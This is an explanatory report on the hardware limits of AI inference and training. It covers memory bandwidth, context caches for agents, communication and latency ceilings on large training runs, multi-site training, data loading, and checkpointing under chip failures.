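A language model is at the low end of the roofline when it writes an answer one token at a time. A model with 70 billion weights stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 70 GB. For one user, generating each token requires reading every weight once and doing two operations with it, or 140 billion operations in all. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, so at two operations per byte the roofline rule limits it to 6.7 trillion operations per second, about a third of 1% of its peak.

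Dividing memory bandwidth by model size gives the same limit in tokens per second. An H100 can read a 70 GB model about 48 times a second, so it can generate at most about 48 tokens a second. Doubling its arithmetic speed would not raise that limit. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed, but its memory delivers 4.8 TB per second, which raises the limit to about 69 tokens a second.

These figures are for a model that uses every weight for every token. A mixture-of-experts model reads only the experts selected for each token, so it can generate text faster for one user.

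Gholami and colleagues showed the effect on an ordinary Intel server processor. They compared GPT-2, which writes one token at a time, with BERT-Base, a model of almost the same size that processes a whole passage at once. The two needed similar amounts of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer at every length of text because it moved far more data for each operation. They tested one request at a time and note that the result may not carry over to long documents, where a model mostly reads, or to large groups of requests.

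Later measurements on AI chips support the same conclusion. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of accelerator, treating arithmetic as the limit on reading the prompt and memory bandwidth as the limit on writing the answer. While writing, the Nvidia chips drew only 45% to 60% of their rated power. That is what one would expect if much of the arithmetic hardware were idle, though power is only an indirect sign of it.

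Some companies have tried to get round the memory wall by keeping the model in SRAM, the very fast memory on the processor itself. Groq's chips work this way and have far more bandwidth per operation than a GPU. But SRAM takes up a lot of silicon. Golden and colleagues calculate that Groq's chip offers about a ninth of the H100's arithmetic speed per unit of area. The chip also holds little data. Across the platforms they compare, running Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 takes from 2 to 576 chips, depending on how much memory each has. In their model, Groq ranks among the best platforms for writing text if communication between chips takes no time, but not once they count that time.

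### Many users and long conversations

The ceiling of 48 tokens a second applies to one user. Serving ten users together, known as batching, raises the operations per byte from two to 20. In the 70 GB example, an H100 would need to serve about 295 users at once before arithmetic became the limit, at roughly 14,000 tokens a second in total.

SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* benchmarks measure the trade-off between total throughput and each user's wait. On a Kimi model with a trillion weights, Nvidia's B300 processed about 2,180 tokens a second per chip with around 24 simultaneous requests and 1,170 with around seven.

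Long conversations weaken the benefit of batching. For each new token, a language model uses what it has computed about every earlier token. Chips store these results in a context cache to avoid recomputing them. Users share the model's weights, but each conversation needs its own cache.

AI agents, which use tools and work through tasks in many steps, have made very long conversations common. vLLM (2026), an open-source inference software project, reports that the median session in AgentX, SemiAnalysis's benchmark of recorded coding work, had 43 turns, and the median input was 142,000 tokens against an output of 444. The same article cites an OpenAI report that by June 2026 Codex, its coding agent, produced 64% of business customers' combined output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT.

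Each turn of such a session repeats nearly everything before it, so the cache saves a great deal of arithmetic. At peak speed, an H200 running the 70-billion-weight model would take about ten seconds to read 142,000 tokens afresh. If all but 1,000 of those tokens are in the cache, it takes less than a tenth of a second.

The cache reduces arithmetic but uses more memory. Suppose it needs 160 kilobytes per token, a plausible size for a model like this one. A context of 142,000 tokens then takes about 23 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory but only 10 GB left after loading the model, which is too little for one such context. An H200 has 141 GB and can hold the model and three such contexts.

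The chip must also read the cache to generate each token. On the H200, this raises the reading per token from 70 GB to 93 GB, so one user's maximum speed falls from 69 tokens a second to about 52. With three users, the chip generates about 104 tokens a second in total. Each token needs its own 23 GB of cache reads, so even with unlimited room for more conversations, the total could not exceed about 210 tokens a second, compared with the 14,000 the arithmetic units could handle.

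Real systems do better than this simple example because developers can compress the cache or have the model read only part of it. Providers also move the caches of idle conversations to cheaper memory and flash drives, according to SemiAnalysis. But the example shows why, with agents, memory size as well as memory bandwidth limits how many people one chip can serve.

### The bandwidth of all chips together

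The discussion so far covers single chips, but buyers can also get more bandwidth by buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB per second, and that this total has grown 4.1x a year. It treats the total as a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models.

Epoch AI estimated total memory bandwidth by multiplying each quarter's chip shipments by the bandwidth of each chip. Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch modeled the switch from one to the other using six public clues about its timing. Using different versions of the chips in the calculation gave growth of 4.0x to 4.5x a year and a total of 68 to 75 million TB per second. The data covers five large chip designers.

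Memory bandwidth has kept pace with arithmetic speed across the whole stock of AI chips since the H100 came out, but it has probably not pulled far ahead. Chipmakers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If the total of 70 million TB per second covers about the same period, the world had roughly 3.5 TB per second of bandwidth for every H100-equivalent, almost exactly what an H100 has. Epoch's estimate that total arithmetic speed has grown 3.3x a year since 2022 suggests that bandwidth grew faster, but growth rates for a total that starts near zero in 2022 depend heavily on the first few quarters.

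This is still better than the long-run trend, in which bandwidth per unit of arithmetic kept falling. Part of the reason is the H200, which added bandwidth but no arithmetic. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, improved both. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, a server with eight of its B200 chips has 64 TB per second of memory bandwidth, or 8 TB per second per chip, 2.4 times as much as an H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that Nvidia achieved this partly by joining two pieces of silicon in one package, because a single piece was nearing the largest size that chipmaking equipment can print.

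### Epoch's Inference Performance Index

The number of agents a chip can serve depends on more than bandwidth. Jason Li of Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, a measure of agent capacity, in November 2026. The index grew 4.6x in a year, while peak arithmetic speed grew 2.6x. It assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. Chips that can compute in low-precision formats score higher.

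*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* breaks down the world's agent capacity in mid-2026 by chip. The B300 and GB300 supplied about 47% of it, the B200 and GB200 another 26%, and Google's TPU v7 about 14%. Per unit of peak arithmetic performance, Blackwell chips had about 2.7 times the agent capacity of all other chips.

The GB300 has an eightfold lead over the H200 on this index but only about 1.7 times its memory bandwidth. Several other improvements contributed. The GB300 has 288 GB of memory, about twice as much as the H200, and the gain in usable space is larger because the model takes up a fixed amount. After loading the 70 GB model from the earlier example, an H200 has 71 GB left for conversations and a GB300 has 218 GB, about three times as much. Blackwell added hardware support for 4-bit arithmetic, which shrinks both the model and the traffic it creates. Nvidia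 also connects 72 GB300s in one rack with fast links, while earlier systems connected eight chips.

Tests on real models support the idea that bandwidth was not the main source of the gain. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, two racks with the same memory bandwidth ran the same version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The GB300 had 1.5 times the memory and 1.5 times the 4-bit speed of the GB200, but up to 2.83 times the throughput per chip. SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to the extra memory, which allowed the work to be divided in a more efficient way that would not fit on the older rack. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* replayed real coding sessions and measured 4.7 times as much throughput per chip on a GB300 rack as on B200 servers, at 72 tokens a second per user.

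The measured gain from newer chips depends heavily on the test. In SemiAnalysis's runs with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, the B300 achieved only 2.1 to 2.5 times the throughput of the H200. The B300 lacks the GB300's rack-wide links, so this is not a direct check on Epoch's 8x, but it shows that the gain can be modest when conversations are short. By contrast, Nvidia reports that a GB300 rack served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 in a benchmark run by the firm Artificial Analysis, with contexts averaging only 27,000 tokens. But the benchmark counts only agents that receive their tokens fast enough, and "up to" refers to the setting where the new rack's advantage is largest.

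| Comparison | Gain in memory bandwidth per chip | Workload | Gain in capacity or throughput | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 over H200 | 1.7x | 262,000 cached tokens, modelled | 8x per chip | Epoch AI |
| B300 over H200 | 1.7x | 8,000-token prompts, measured | 2.1x to 2.5x per chip | SemiAnalysis |
| GB300 over GB200 | None | 8,000-token prompts, measured | Up to 2.83x per chip | SemiAnalysis |
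| GB300 over B200 | None | Recorded coding sessions, measured | 4.7x per chip | SemiAnalysis |
| GB300 over H200 | 1.7x | Contexts averaging 27,000 tokens, measured | Up to 20x per megawatt | Nvidia |

Epoch's index doesn't account for software maturity or differences between models, and in Epoch's test on Kimi K3 a GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. If every chip delivers half its predicted capacity, the 4.6x growth rate is unchanged. If only the B300 and GB300 do, and hardly any of them had shipped a year earlier, growth falls to about 3.5x, still well above the 2.6x for arithmetic.

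Epoch expects agent capacity to grow more slowly. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6x growth in total capacity. If the capacity added by sales keeps growing 3.3x a year, total capacity would grow about 3.6x over the following year, and its growth rate would then fall towards 3.3x a year. Nvidia's next chip, the Vera Rubin VR200, will also bring a smaller jump (about 2.2x) than the GB300 did.

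Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput* relays Nvidia's claim that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times Blackwell's throughput per watt. That isn't directly comparable with the 2.2x figure, which is per chip, and Nvidia chose the conditions behind its claim. No independent source has confirmed the 30x, so 2.2x is the safer basis for a forecast.

Demand may outpace even the faster estimates. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of computing power is likely soon if current trends continue, especially for agents with long contexts, and that it would raise the price of the best models. Demand for HBM already exceeded production in early 2026, and prices jumped.

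## How large can one training run grow before communication between chips holds it back?

Adding chips increases both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, but it also means each chip has to wait for data from more of the others. Groups of chips train separate copies of the model and must average their gradients at every step to keep the copies from diverging. The chips that share one copy must also pass each other partial results at every layer, or stage, of the network.

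The time one exchange takes depends on two properties of the link:

time for a message = latency + size / bandwidth

Latency is the delay before the first byte arrives. On a link with a latency of 4 microseconds (millionths of a second) and a bandwidth of 50 GB per second, a 1 GB message takes 20 milliseconds, with latency a negligible part. A 1 KB message takes just over 4 microseconds, nearly all of it latency. Spreading a run over more chips increases total traffic but also cuts the work into smaller pieces, so messages shrink and latency matters more.

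### When communication takes over a step

Without overlap, the time per step is roughly

arithmetic per step / (number of chips × speed per chip) + communication time

and adding chips reliably shrinks only the first term. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each batch has 4 million tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so a step takes 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Let each chip do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and receive 50 GB per second, and let 1,000 chips share each copy of the model.

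With 100,000 chips, the arithmetic for a step takes 0.24 seconds. To average the gradients, each chip must receive about two numbers for every weight it holds, first the partial sums and then the finished ones. At one byte per number, that is 2 GB, which takes 0.04 seconds. With a million chips in 1,000 copies, the arithmetic takes 0.024 seconds but the exchange still takes 0.04, so ten times as many chips make the step only 4.4 times as fast. If arithmetic and communication overlapped perfectly, the speedup would be six times.

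Developers can instead assign more chips to each copy of the model, but this also has diminishing returns. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that quadrupling the chips that share a copy's matrices cuts each chip's arithmetic to a quarter but only halves the data it must receive. When bandwidth is the limit, they expect utilisation to fall with roughly the third or fourth root of the number of chips. At the fourth root, 16 times as many chips would run at half the utilisation, so training would be eight times as fast. When latency is the limit, extra chips add no speed.

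### The critical batch size

A larger batch gives every chip more arithmetic to do between gradient exchanges. It also makes the gradient more accurate, because the average covers more examples, and beyond some point the extra accuracy is of little use. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from earlier research at OpenAI for the progress made in one step:

progress per step = largest possible progress / (1 + *c*/*b*)

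Here *b* is the batch size and *c* is the critical batch size. A batch of size *c* gets half of the largest possible progress, and a batch ten times as large gets 91% of it. The larger batch uses ten times as much data and arithmetic for 1.8 times as much progress.

The critical batch size rises as models improve. When a model already predicts well, its predictions differ only subtly from real text, so it takes more examples to detect how to correct them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph infer from this that the critical batch size grows with about the sixth root of training computation, so a run a million times larger could use batches ten times larger. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported growth closer to the cube root, which would allow batches a hundred times larger. But it trained many of its models on more data than is optimal for their size, so the result may not apply to other training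 runs.

### The latency wall

Larger models need more training data. A 2022 DeepMind study known as Chinchilla found that developers get the most out of their computing power with about 20 tokens per weight. A model with *N* weights then takes about 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*², FLOP. Doubling the model doubles the number of tokens, and unless the critical batch size doubles too, the run needs more steps in sequence. Each step has a minimum duration, because the data must go through every stage in order, forwards and then backwards, however many chips share the work. This gives

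shortest possible run = number of steps × number of stages × minimum time per stage

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated this limit, which it calls the latency wall. Starting a matrix multiplication on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, takes at least 4.5 µs even when the matrix is tiny. Combining the results across an eight-chip server takes another 9.2 µs. A stage has four multiplications in sequence, and data passes through them forward and backward, so each stage takes at least 8 × 13.7 µs, or about 110 µs.

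Epoch rounded this up to 120 µs and assumed batches of 60 million tokens (the rumoured figure for GPT-4) and a nine-month training run. The largest model that could be trained under these assumptions has 700 trillion weights and takes 6 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. By Epoch's rule for how models grow, it would have about 900 stages, so each training step would last at least 0.11 seconds. Training it on 14 quadrillion tokens would take about 230 million steps, or roughly nine months.

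In practice, a run that large would have to split each matrix across several servers. In a standard tree-shaped network, latency grows with the logarithm of the number of servers exchanging data. With 16 servers, Epoch's latency estimate rises to 50 µs per multiplication and 400 µs per stage, which lowers the ceiling to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. After allowing for uncertainty and letting the batch size grow with the cube root of model size, Epoch put the ceiling at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP.

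Epoch's calculation builds on Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's work, and their own ceiling is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. For a model that uses every weight for every token, their formula amounts to

largest run in FLOP = (3/160) × (*b* × *t* / (*s* × *l*))²

where *b* is the batch size in tokens, *t* the length of the run, *s* the number of stages and *l* the latency of one multiplication. They assume 4 million tokens, three months, 100 stages and 9 µs. Because of the square, doubling the batch size or the length of the run quadruples the ceiling, and doubling the latency or the number of stages cuts it to a quarter.

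The close match between the two ceilings is partly luck. Epoch's 6 × 10³¹ case assumes 15 times the batch size and three times the running time of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's, but each step takes 30 times as long because the model has more stages and each is slower. These differences nearly cancel, changing the ceiling by a factor of only (15 × 3 / 30)² = 2.25. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's ceiling would be about 2,000 times higher if they kept their shorter steps but used Epoch's batch size and running time.

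### Bandwidth becomes a problem sooner

A run can become inefficient well before it reaches the latency wall because the links between its chips have too little bandwidth. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs of different sizes, searched for the best way to divide each among its chips, and recorded the size at which utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip sustains. For H100s in eight-chip servers on an ordinary data-centre network, this happened at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Servers with the older A100 stayed above 80% up to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The H100 server does arithmetic 3.2x as fast as the A100 server but has only twice the network bandwidth.

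The table gives their results for H100s and models that use every weight. The last column gives the year the largest run would reach each threshold if it grew 5x a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025.

| Assumption | Utilisation falls below 80% at | Year reached at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2027 |
| Latency ten times lower | 1 × 10²⁹ | 2028 |
| In-server link speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 2029 |
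| Both of these improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 2032 |
| Baseline hardware, but batch size grows with the cube root of computation | 3 × 10³³ | 2035 |

Better hardware helps much more when latency and bandwidth improve together, because if only one improves, the other soon becomes the limit. Faster growth in batch size would help most, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call that scenario rather optimistic, and with growth of 5x a year, the supply of chips would run out before a run got as large as that scenario allows.

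Grok 4's training run used a fortieth of the compute at the baseline threshold. Epoch's latency ceiling is 6,000 to 200,000 times the size of that run. If training compute grows 5x a year, runs would reach the ceiling between late 2030 and early 2033. Cost might limit them sooner. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices for H100s.

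Some of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumptions are optimistic. Their simulated chips never fail, and in sparse models every expert gets an equal share of the tokens. But their baseline is out of date, because newer systems, such as Nvidia's GB300 racks and Google's Ironwood pods, extend fast links well beyond eight chips. The pair calculated that bandwidth would no longer limit an H100 system with fast links between servers, and that latency would set the efficient maximum at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. For developers with such systems, an efficient maximum of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is probably too low. Even on ordinary networks, runs can grow beyond that at lower utilisation.

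### How today's runs respond to the network

These limits come from theory, because nobody can test a run of 10²⁹ FLOP. In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) recorded real workloads at smaller scales and calculated how they would perform on other networks. They used Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with 200 gigabit-per-second (Gbps) links, and a Microsoft cluster with 800 Gbps links. Their largest recording, of xAI's 314-billion-weight model Grok-1 on 4,096 GPUs, contains more than 16 billion operations.

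A recording shows which operations had to wait for which others. Bonato and colleagues turned these dependencies into a linear programme, a set of inequalities that a computer can solve for the shortest possible running time. They solved it for many values of latency and bandwidth. One programme for the whole Grok recording would have needed an estimated 34 TB of memory, so they solved each distinct type of exchange once and reused the answer. A training step of an 8-billion-weight Llama model had 202 exchanges per GPU but only 15 distinct types. For Grok on 4,096 GPUs, the calculated time was within 10% of the measured time.

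The two main training workloads reacted very differently:

| | Llama, 70 billion weights, 128 GPUs | Grok-1, 4,096 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | Steep slowdown below 200 Gbps, and nearly 30x slower at 20 Gbps | Almost no effect |
| Latency | Little effect below about 100 µs | Little effect below about 50 µs, then a steady slowdown |

For Llama, raising bandwidth from 100 to 200 Gbps roughly halved the time per step, but raising it from 800 to 1,600 Gbps nearly doubled the cost of the network for a small gain in speed. Latency had a negligible effect on either model within the range of current data-centre networks, about 1 to 50 µs.

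Sensitivity to latency grew with the number of chips. Raising latency from 4 µs to 1 millisecond slowed Grok by less than 0.3% on 16 GPUs, but on 4,096 GPUs it lengthened each step from about 11 seconds to 31. At that scale, and at latencies above 50 µs, about 22,500 messages had to follow one another. At 4 µs each, they would take at most 0.09 seconds, under 1% of the step. Latency therefore adds little to training time today, as Epoch's calculation implies, but its effect grows with scale.

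Occasional delays did little harm. When 1% of Grok's messages took 250 µs instead of 5 µs, the slowdown was at most 1%. When 10% of messages were delayed this much, it was 5%.

The results are best cases, because the method ignores congestion and rerouting. It also holds chip speed constant. Bonato and colleagues caution that faster chips could spend more time waiting for communication, so a network that is more than adequate for Grok-1 today may not stay that way.

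### Training across several sites

Developers may spread a run over several sites if no single location can supply enough power. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km per second, so a message between sites 1,000 km apart takes at least 5 milliseconds. If every link in the Grok run were that slow, its 22,500 sequential messages would add almost two minutes to an 11-second step. Developers therefore keep the chips that share a copy of the model at one site and send only gradients between sites.

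Sites can exchange gradients over much longer distances because they do so only once per step. Epoch considered an 11,000 km loop of fibre joining the main US data-centre hubs. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go round, and averaging the gradients takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run has time for about 240 million such exchanges. With 60 million tokens per batch, latency would cap the run at about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, the same as Epoch's estimate for chips that exchange partial results within a server.

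Bandwidth is the tighter limit. A model with 16 trillion weights has 16 TB of gradients at one byte each, and sending them round the loop twice through one switch of 51.2 terabits per second takes 5 seconds. At that rate, a 300-day run is limited to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But companies can install more switches and fibre, and Epoch estimated that by 2030 they could have 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second between sites, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The cost looks manageable, since a 6,000 km transatlantic cable with a capacity of 200 terabits per second cost $165 million, while the runs may cost hundreds of billions.

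According to Jouppi and colleagues, Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips in multiple data centres, averaging gradients at every step. The run's goodput, the share of running time that yielded lasting progress after failures and restarts, was 93%, compared with 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. These figures don't measure the time chips spent waiting for data during normal operation, and Jouppi and colleagues don't give the distance between the data centres.

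Google uses optical links within each pod to keep large groups of chips working. Since TPU v4, it has wired chips into blocks of 64 with electrical cables and joined the blocks through optical circuit switches, which use tiny movable mirrors to redirect light from one fibre to another in milliseconds. When a block breaks, the switches connect a spare in its place. An Ironwood pod depends on 2,304 host computers, and if each independently worked 99.9% of the time, all would be working at once only about 10% of the time. The switches let a large run use the chips and links that work, but they don't make the links faster.

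Sites can also exchange data less often. DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers proposed in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes and start again from the same weights. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports tests on models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights. DiLoCo cut total communication more than 100-fold, and the resulting models still predicted text better than models trained the ordinary way on the same number of tokens. The researchers had expected some loss of quality.

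In Epoch's 16-trillion-weight example, a 100-fold cut would reduce the exchange from 5 seconds per step to an average of 0.05. But DiLoCo would not change the latency wall inside each site, because chips that share a copy still exchange partial results at every stage. The tests were also tiny by current standards. Training a 10-billion-weight model on 20 tokens per weight takes about 10²² FLOP, some 40,000 times less than Grok 4 took, so the tests don't show whether quality holds up at the scale where developers would need the method.

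Google DeepMind and Google Research continued this work in April 2026 with a successor that aims for resilience as well as low communication, presented in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Outside the large companies, groups of volunteers hope to use similar methods to train models on scattered computers over the public internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this use from a single company linking its own clusters.

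Large companies are better placed to reach record scale because they can lay dedicated fibre between sites. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI notes that Microsoft and Google are building linked gigawatt-scale data centres, which could split a 10-gigawatt run into ten blocks. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches such a run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

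## Can storage and data access keep up?

Storage feeds training data to the chips, holds checkpoints that save a run's progress, and keeps the raw text, images and video from which developers build training sets. During inference, it can also keep the context of idle conversations. These loads grow at very different rates as the rest of the stack grows.

### Reading text and video

Text takes up little space. In 2024, Epoch AI put the largest known training sets at about 15 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, for 72 days on 16,000 H100s. If that run read 15 trillion tokens, its average rate was

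15 × 10¹² tokens / 6.2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.4 million tokens a second

At four bytes per token, this is about 10 MB a second for the whole cluster, which a laptop's drive could deliver. The load also grows more slowly than computation. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run with 100 times the computation uses ten times as many tokens, so if computation per run grows 5x a year, the text needed grows only about 2.2x a year. Even the largest run in Epoch's latency calculation, with 14 quadrillion tokens in nine months, would read only about 2.4 GB a second.

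Video takes up far more storage per token than text. Suppose one second of compressed high-definition video takes up 0.6 MB. Epoch AI guessed that future models would need about 22 tokens for it. Each token would then correspond to about 28 KB on disk, roughly 7,000 times as much as a text token. A run that processed tokens as fast as Llama 3.1's, but trained only on video, would have to read nearly 70 GB and decode 110,000 seconds of video every second.

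Less efficient encoding reduces this load, because the chips do more arithmetic on each image and so read data more slowly. Chameleon, an earlier model that handles both text and images, uses 1,024 tokens per image. With that encoding and one image per second of video, the same run would read only about 1.5 GB a second.

### Where chips wait for data

Fast drives alone don't prevent stalls, because CPUs must unpack and convert the data before an accelerator can use it. *Optimizing High-Throughput Distributed Data Pipelines for Reproducible Deep Learning at Scale* (2026) describes a training job that used its GPUs only 10–15% of the time. GPU use rose to about 80% when the engineers substituted a much larger artificial model, so the GPUs in the original job had been waiting for data. Keeping part of the dataset in memory raised GPU use above 60%, which pointed to slow reads over the network.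 But copying the raw files to local disks didn't help, because the CPUs were still converting each batch just before the GPU needed it.

*MinatoLoader* (2025) reports a similar problem in image segmentation, where a model marks the objects in a picture. GPU use averaged 57.4%, even with 12 software workers preparing data in parallel. Most images were ready quickly, but one slow image could hold up its whole batch. Both papers studied jobs with known problems, so their figures show how bad stalls can get but not how common they are.

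Slow samples do more harm in larger training runs. *DataHelix* (2026) points out that when chips train in step, they all have to wait for the slowest data loader. If each loader is late in one step out of 1,000, a run with 1,000 independent loaders has at least one late loader in 63% of its steps. With 10,000 loaders, this happens in practically every step. Giving every chip the same number of samples works for text but can cause delays with video, because a long video takes far more preparation than a short one.

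The industry consortium MLCommons tests storage systems with a benchmark called MLPerf Storage. The benchmark replaces the model's computation with a timed pause, so a company can test its storage without owning the GPUs (NVIDIA, 2026). StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* lists the September 2026 results. The fastest system in the image-training test read 543.9 GiB a second and fed 99 simulated B200 chips, or about 5.9 GB a second per chip. Each simulated chip therefore read data more than twice as fast as the whole 14-quadrillion-token text run would.

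At that rate, 100,000 B200s would need about 590 TB a second. Aurora, a US government supercomputer with 63,744 GPUs, has storage bandwidth of 30 TB a second, according to a talk published by SNIA (2025), a storage-industry association. That is about 0.5 GB a second per GPU, a twelfth of the rate in the image test. Developers can avoid much of the load by converting images once and storing the compact result. The test represents an unusually data-heavy job, but it shows that storage designed for a text cluster could fall far short if the same cluster trained on raw images.

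The benchmark doesn't yet give a reliable growth rate. Systems in the 2025 round served about twice as many chips as those in the previous round, but the 2026 round switched from simulated H100s to B200s, so its results aren't comparable with earlier ones. Several leading suppliers, including VAST Data, WEKA and DDN, didn't take part in 2026.

### How often to save

In a text training run, checkpoints put more load on storage than the training data does. According to MLCommons, a checkpoint of a trillion-weight model takes up about 15 TB. Of that, 13.2 TB is optimiser state, the running statistics that the training software uses to decide how far to change each weight, and the rest is the weights.

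If a run saves too often, it wastes time writing. If it saves too seldom, each failure destroys more work. Let *d* be the time to save, *M* the average time between failures and *t* the interval between saves. Saving takes up a share *d*/*t* of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway through an interval, so repeated work takes up another *t*/(2*M*). The total loss is

*d*/*t* + *t*/(2*M*)

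In 1974, John Young showed that the best interval is approximately

*t* = √(2*dM*)

which makes the two losses equal and their sum √(2*d*/*M*). With a one-minute save and a failure every three hours, the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes, and the run loses about 10.5% of its time.

If developers use ten times as many chips and each chip fails as often as before, a failure comes every 18 minutes. The loss then rises to about 33%, unless saving also becomes ten times faster. The formula is rough here because it assumes that saves and the intervals between them are short compared with the time between failures. John Daly published a more accurate version in 2006. Neither loss figure includes the time to restart the run.

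| Time to save | Time between failures | Best interval | Time lost, without restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 hours | 19 minutes | 10.5% |
| 1 minute | 18 minutes | 6 minutes | 33% |
| 6 seconds | 18 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 10.5% |
| 17.7 seconds | 18 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 18% |
| 0.9 seconds | 18 minutes | 44 seconds | 4% |

The 17.7 seconds in the table is the fastest time StorageReview reports from the 2026 benchmark for saving a 1.25-trillion-weight model. Everpure's system wrote 877.5 GiB a second. The 0.9 seconds is an estimate for saving to the memory of nearby CPUs.

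### How often the largest runs fail

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's run on about 16,000 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days. Engineers had planned 47 of these interruptions. The other 419 were unplanned and occurred about once every three hours. That amounts to one failure for every 50,000 hours of running time per GPU, or nearly six years.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, about 40% fewer than in the Llama 3 run. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the job was interrupted about every 2.6 hours. Faulty GPU arithmetic had been the most common cause of failure, but it fell to fourth after Meta learned to isolate bad machines quickly. HBM faults are now the leading cause, accounting for 155 of 678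 unexpected interruptions.

| Meta's training runs | Time between failures | GPU-hours per failure | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,000 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 50,000 | Over 90% |
| Newer job, 32,000 GPUs | 2.6 hours | 83,000 | 95–97% |
| 100,000 GPUs, all restarting together | 18 minutes | 30,000 | 44% |
| 100,000 GPUs, with copies restarting separately | 18 minutes | 30,000 | 80% |

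Failures at 100,000 GPUs were more frequent than the formula's usual assumption of a constant failure rate per chip would predict. At the 32,000-GPU job's rate per chip, a 100,000-GPU job would fail about every 50 minutes, but Meta's figure is 18 minutes. The larger cluster spans several buildings, which may give it more ways to fail. Meta had found earlier that the time between failures followed theory, but it had checked only jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs.

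The 44% is also optimistic because it doesn't subtract the work that the run must repeat from its last checkpoint. It subtracts only the ten minutes or so that the whole run stalled after each failure, which left eight of every 18 minutes for training. Meta normally writes a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. If failures occur at random, a run that fails every 18 minutes on average would get from one such checkpoint to the next only about one time in six.

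Storage caused only part of the ten-minute stall. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, while the time to start the software and load the checkpoint barely grew. But the first training step after a restart could take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, partly because the data loaders had to refill their queues.

Salpekar and colleagues cut the stall to three minutes by restarting only the part of the run that failed. Their system trains 10 to 20 copies of the model, each on thousands of GPUs. If a GPU fails, its copy stops and the others keep training. Once repaired, the copy fetches the latest weights from the memory of a healthy copy, contributes a gradient of zero for one step, and finishes that step with the same weights as the rest. This raised effective training time to 80%. They measured the stall in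 a single experiment with 98,000 GPUs and tested the effect on model quality with only 256.

### Can saving get faster?

MLCommons estimates that a 100,000-chip cluster should save a checkpoint every 1.5 minutes and take no more than 4.4 seconds to do it. Writing a 15 TB checkpoint in that time requires about 3.4 TB a second, almost four times the speed of Everpure's system. Buying enough equipment would close this gap, since Everpure's write speed rose from 327.6 GiB a second with ten storage machines to 877.5 GiB a second with 30. Aurora's storage, at 30 TB a second, could write the checkpoint in half a second.

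The required write speed will grow quickly, though. Young's loss stays constant only if the time to save a checkpoint shrinks as fast as the time between failures, so write speed must grow in proportion to model size times the number of chips. If training compute per run grows 5x a year, the Chinchilla rule makes models 2.2x larger each year, and Epoch found that the number of chips per run has grown 1.69x a year. Write speed would then have to grow about 3.8x a year. At that rate, the requirement would rise from MLCommons' 3.4 TB a second to more than Aurora's speed in less than two years.

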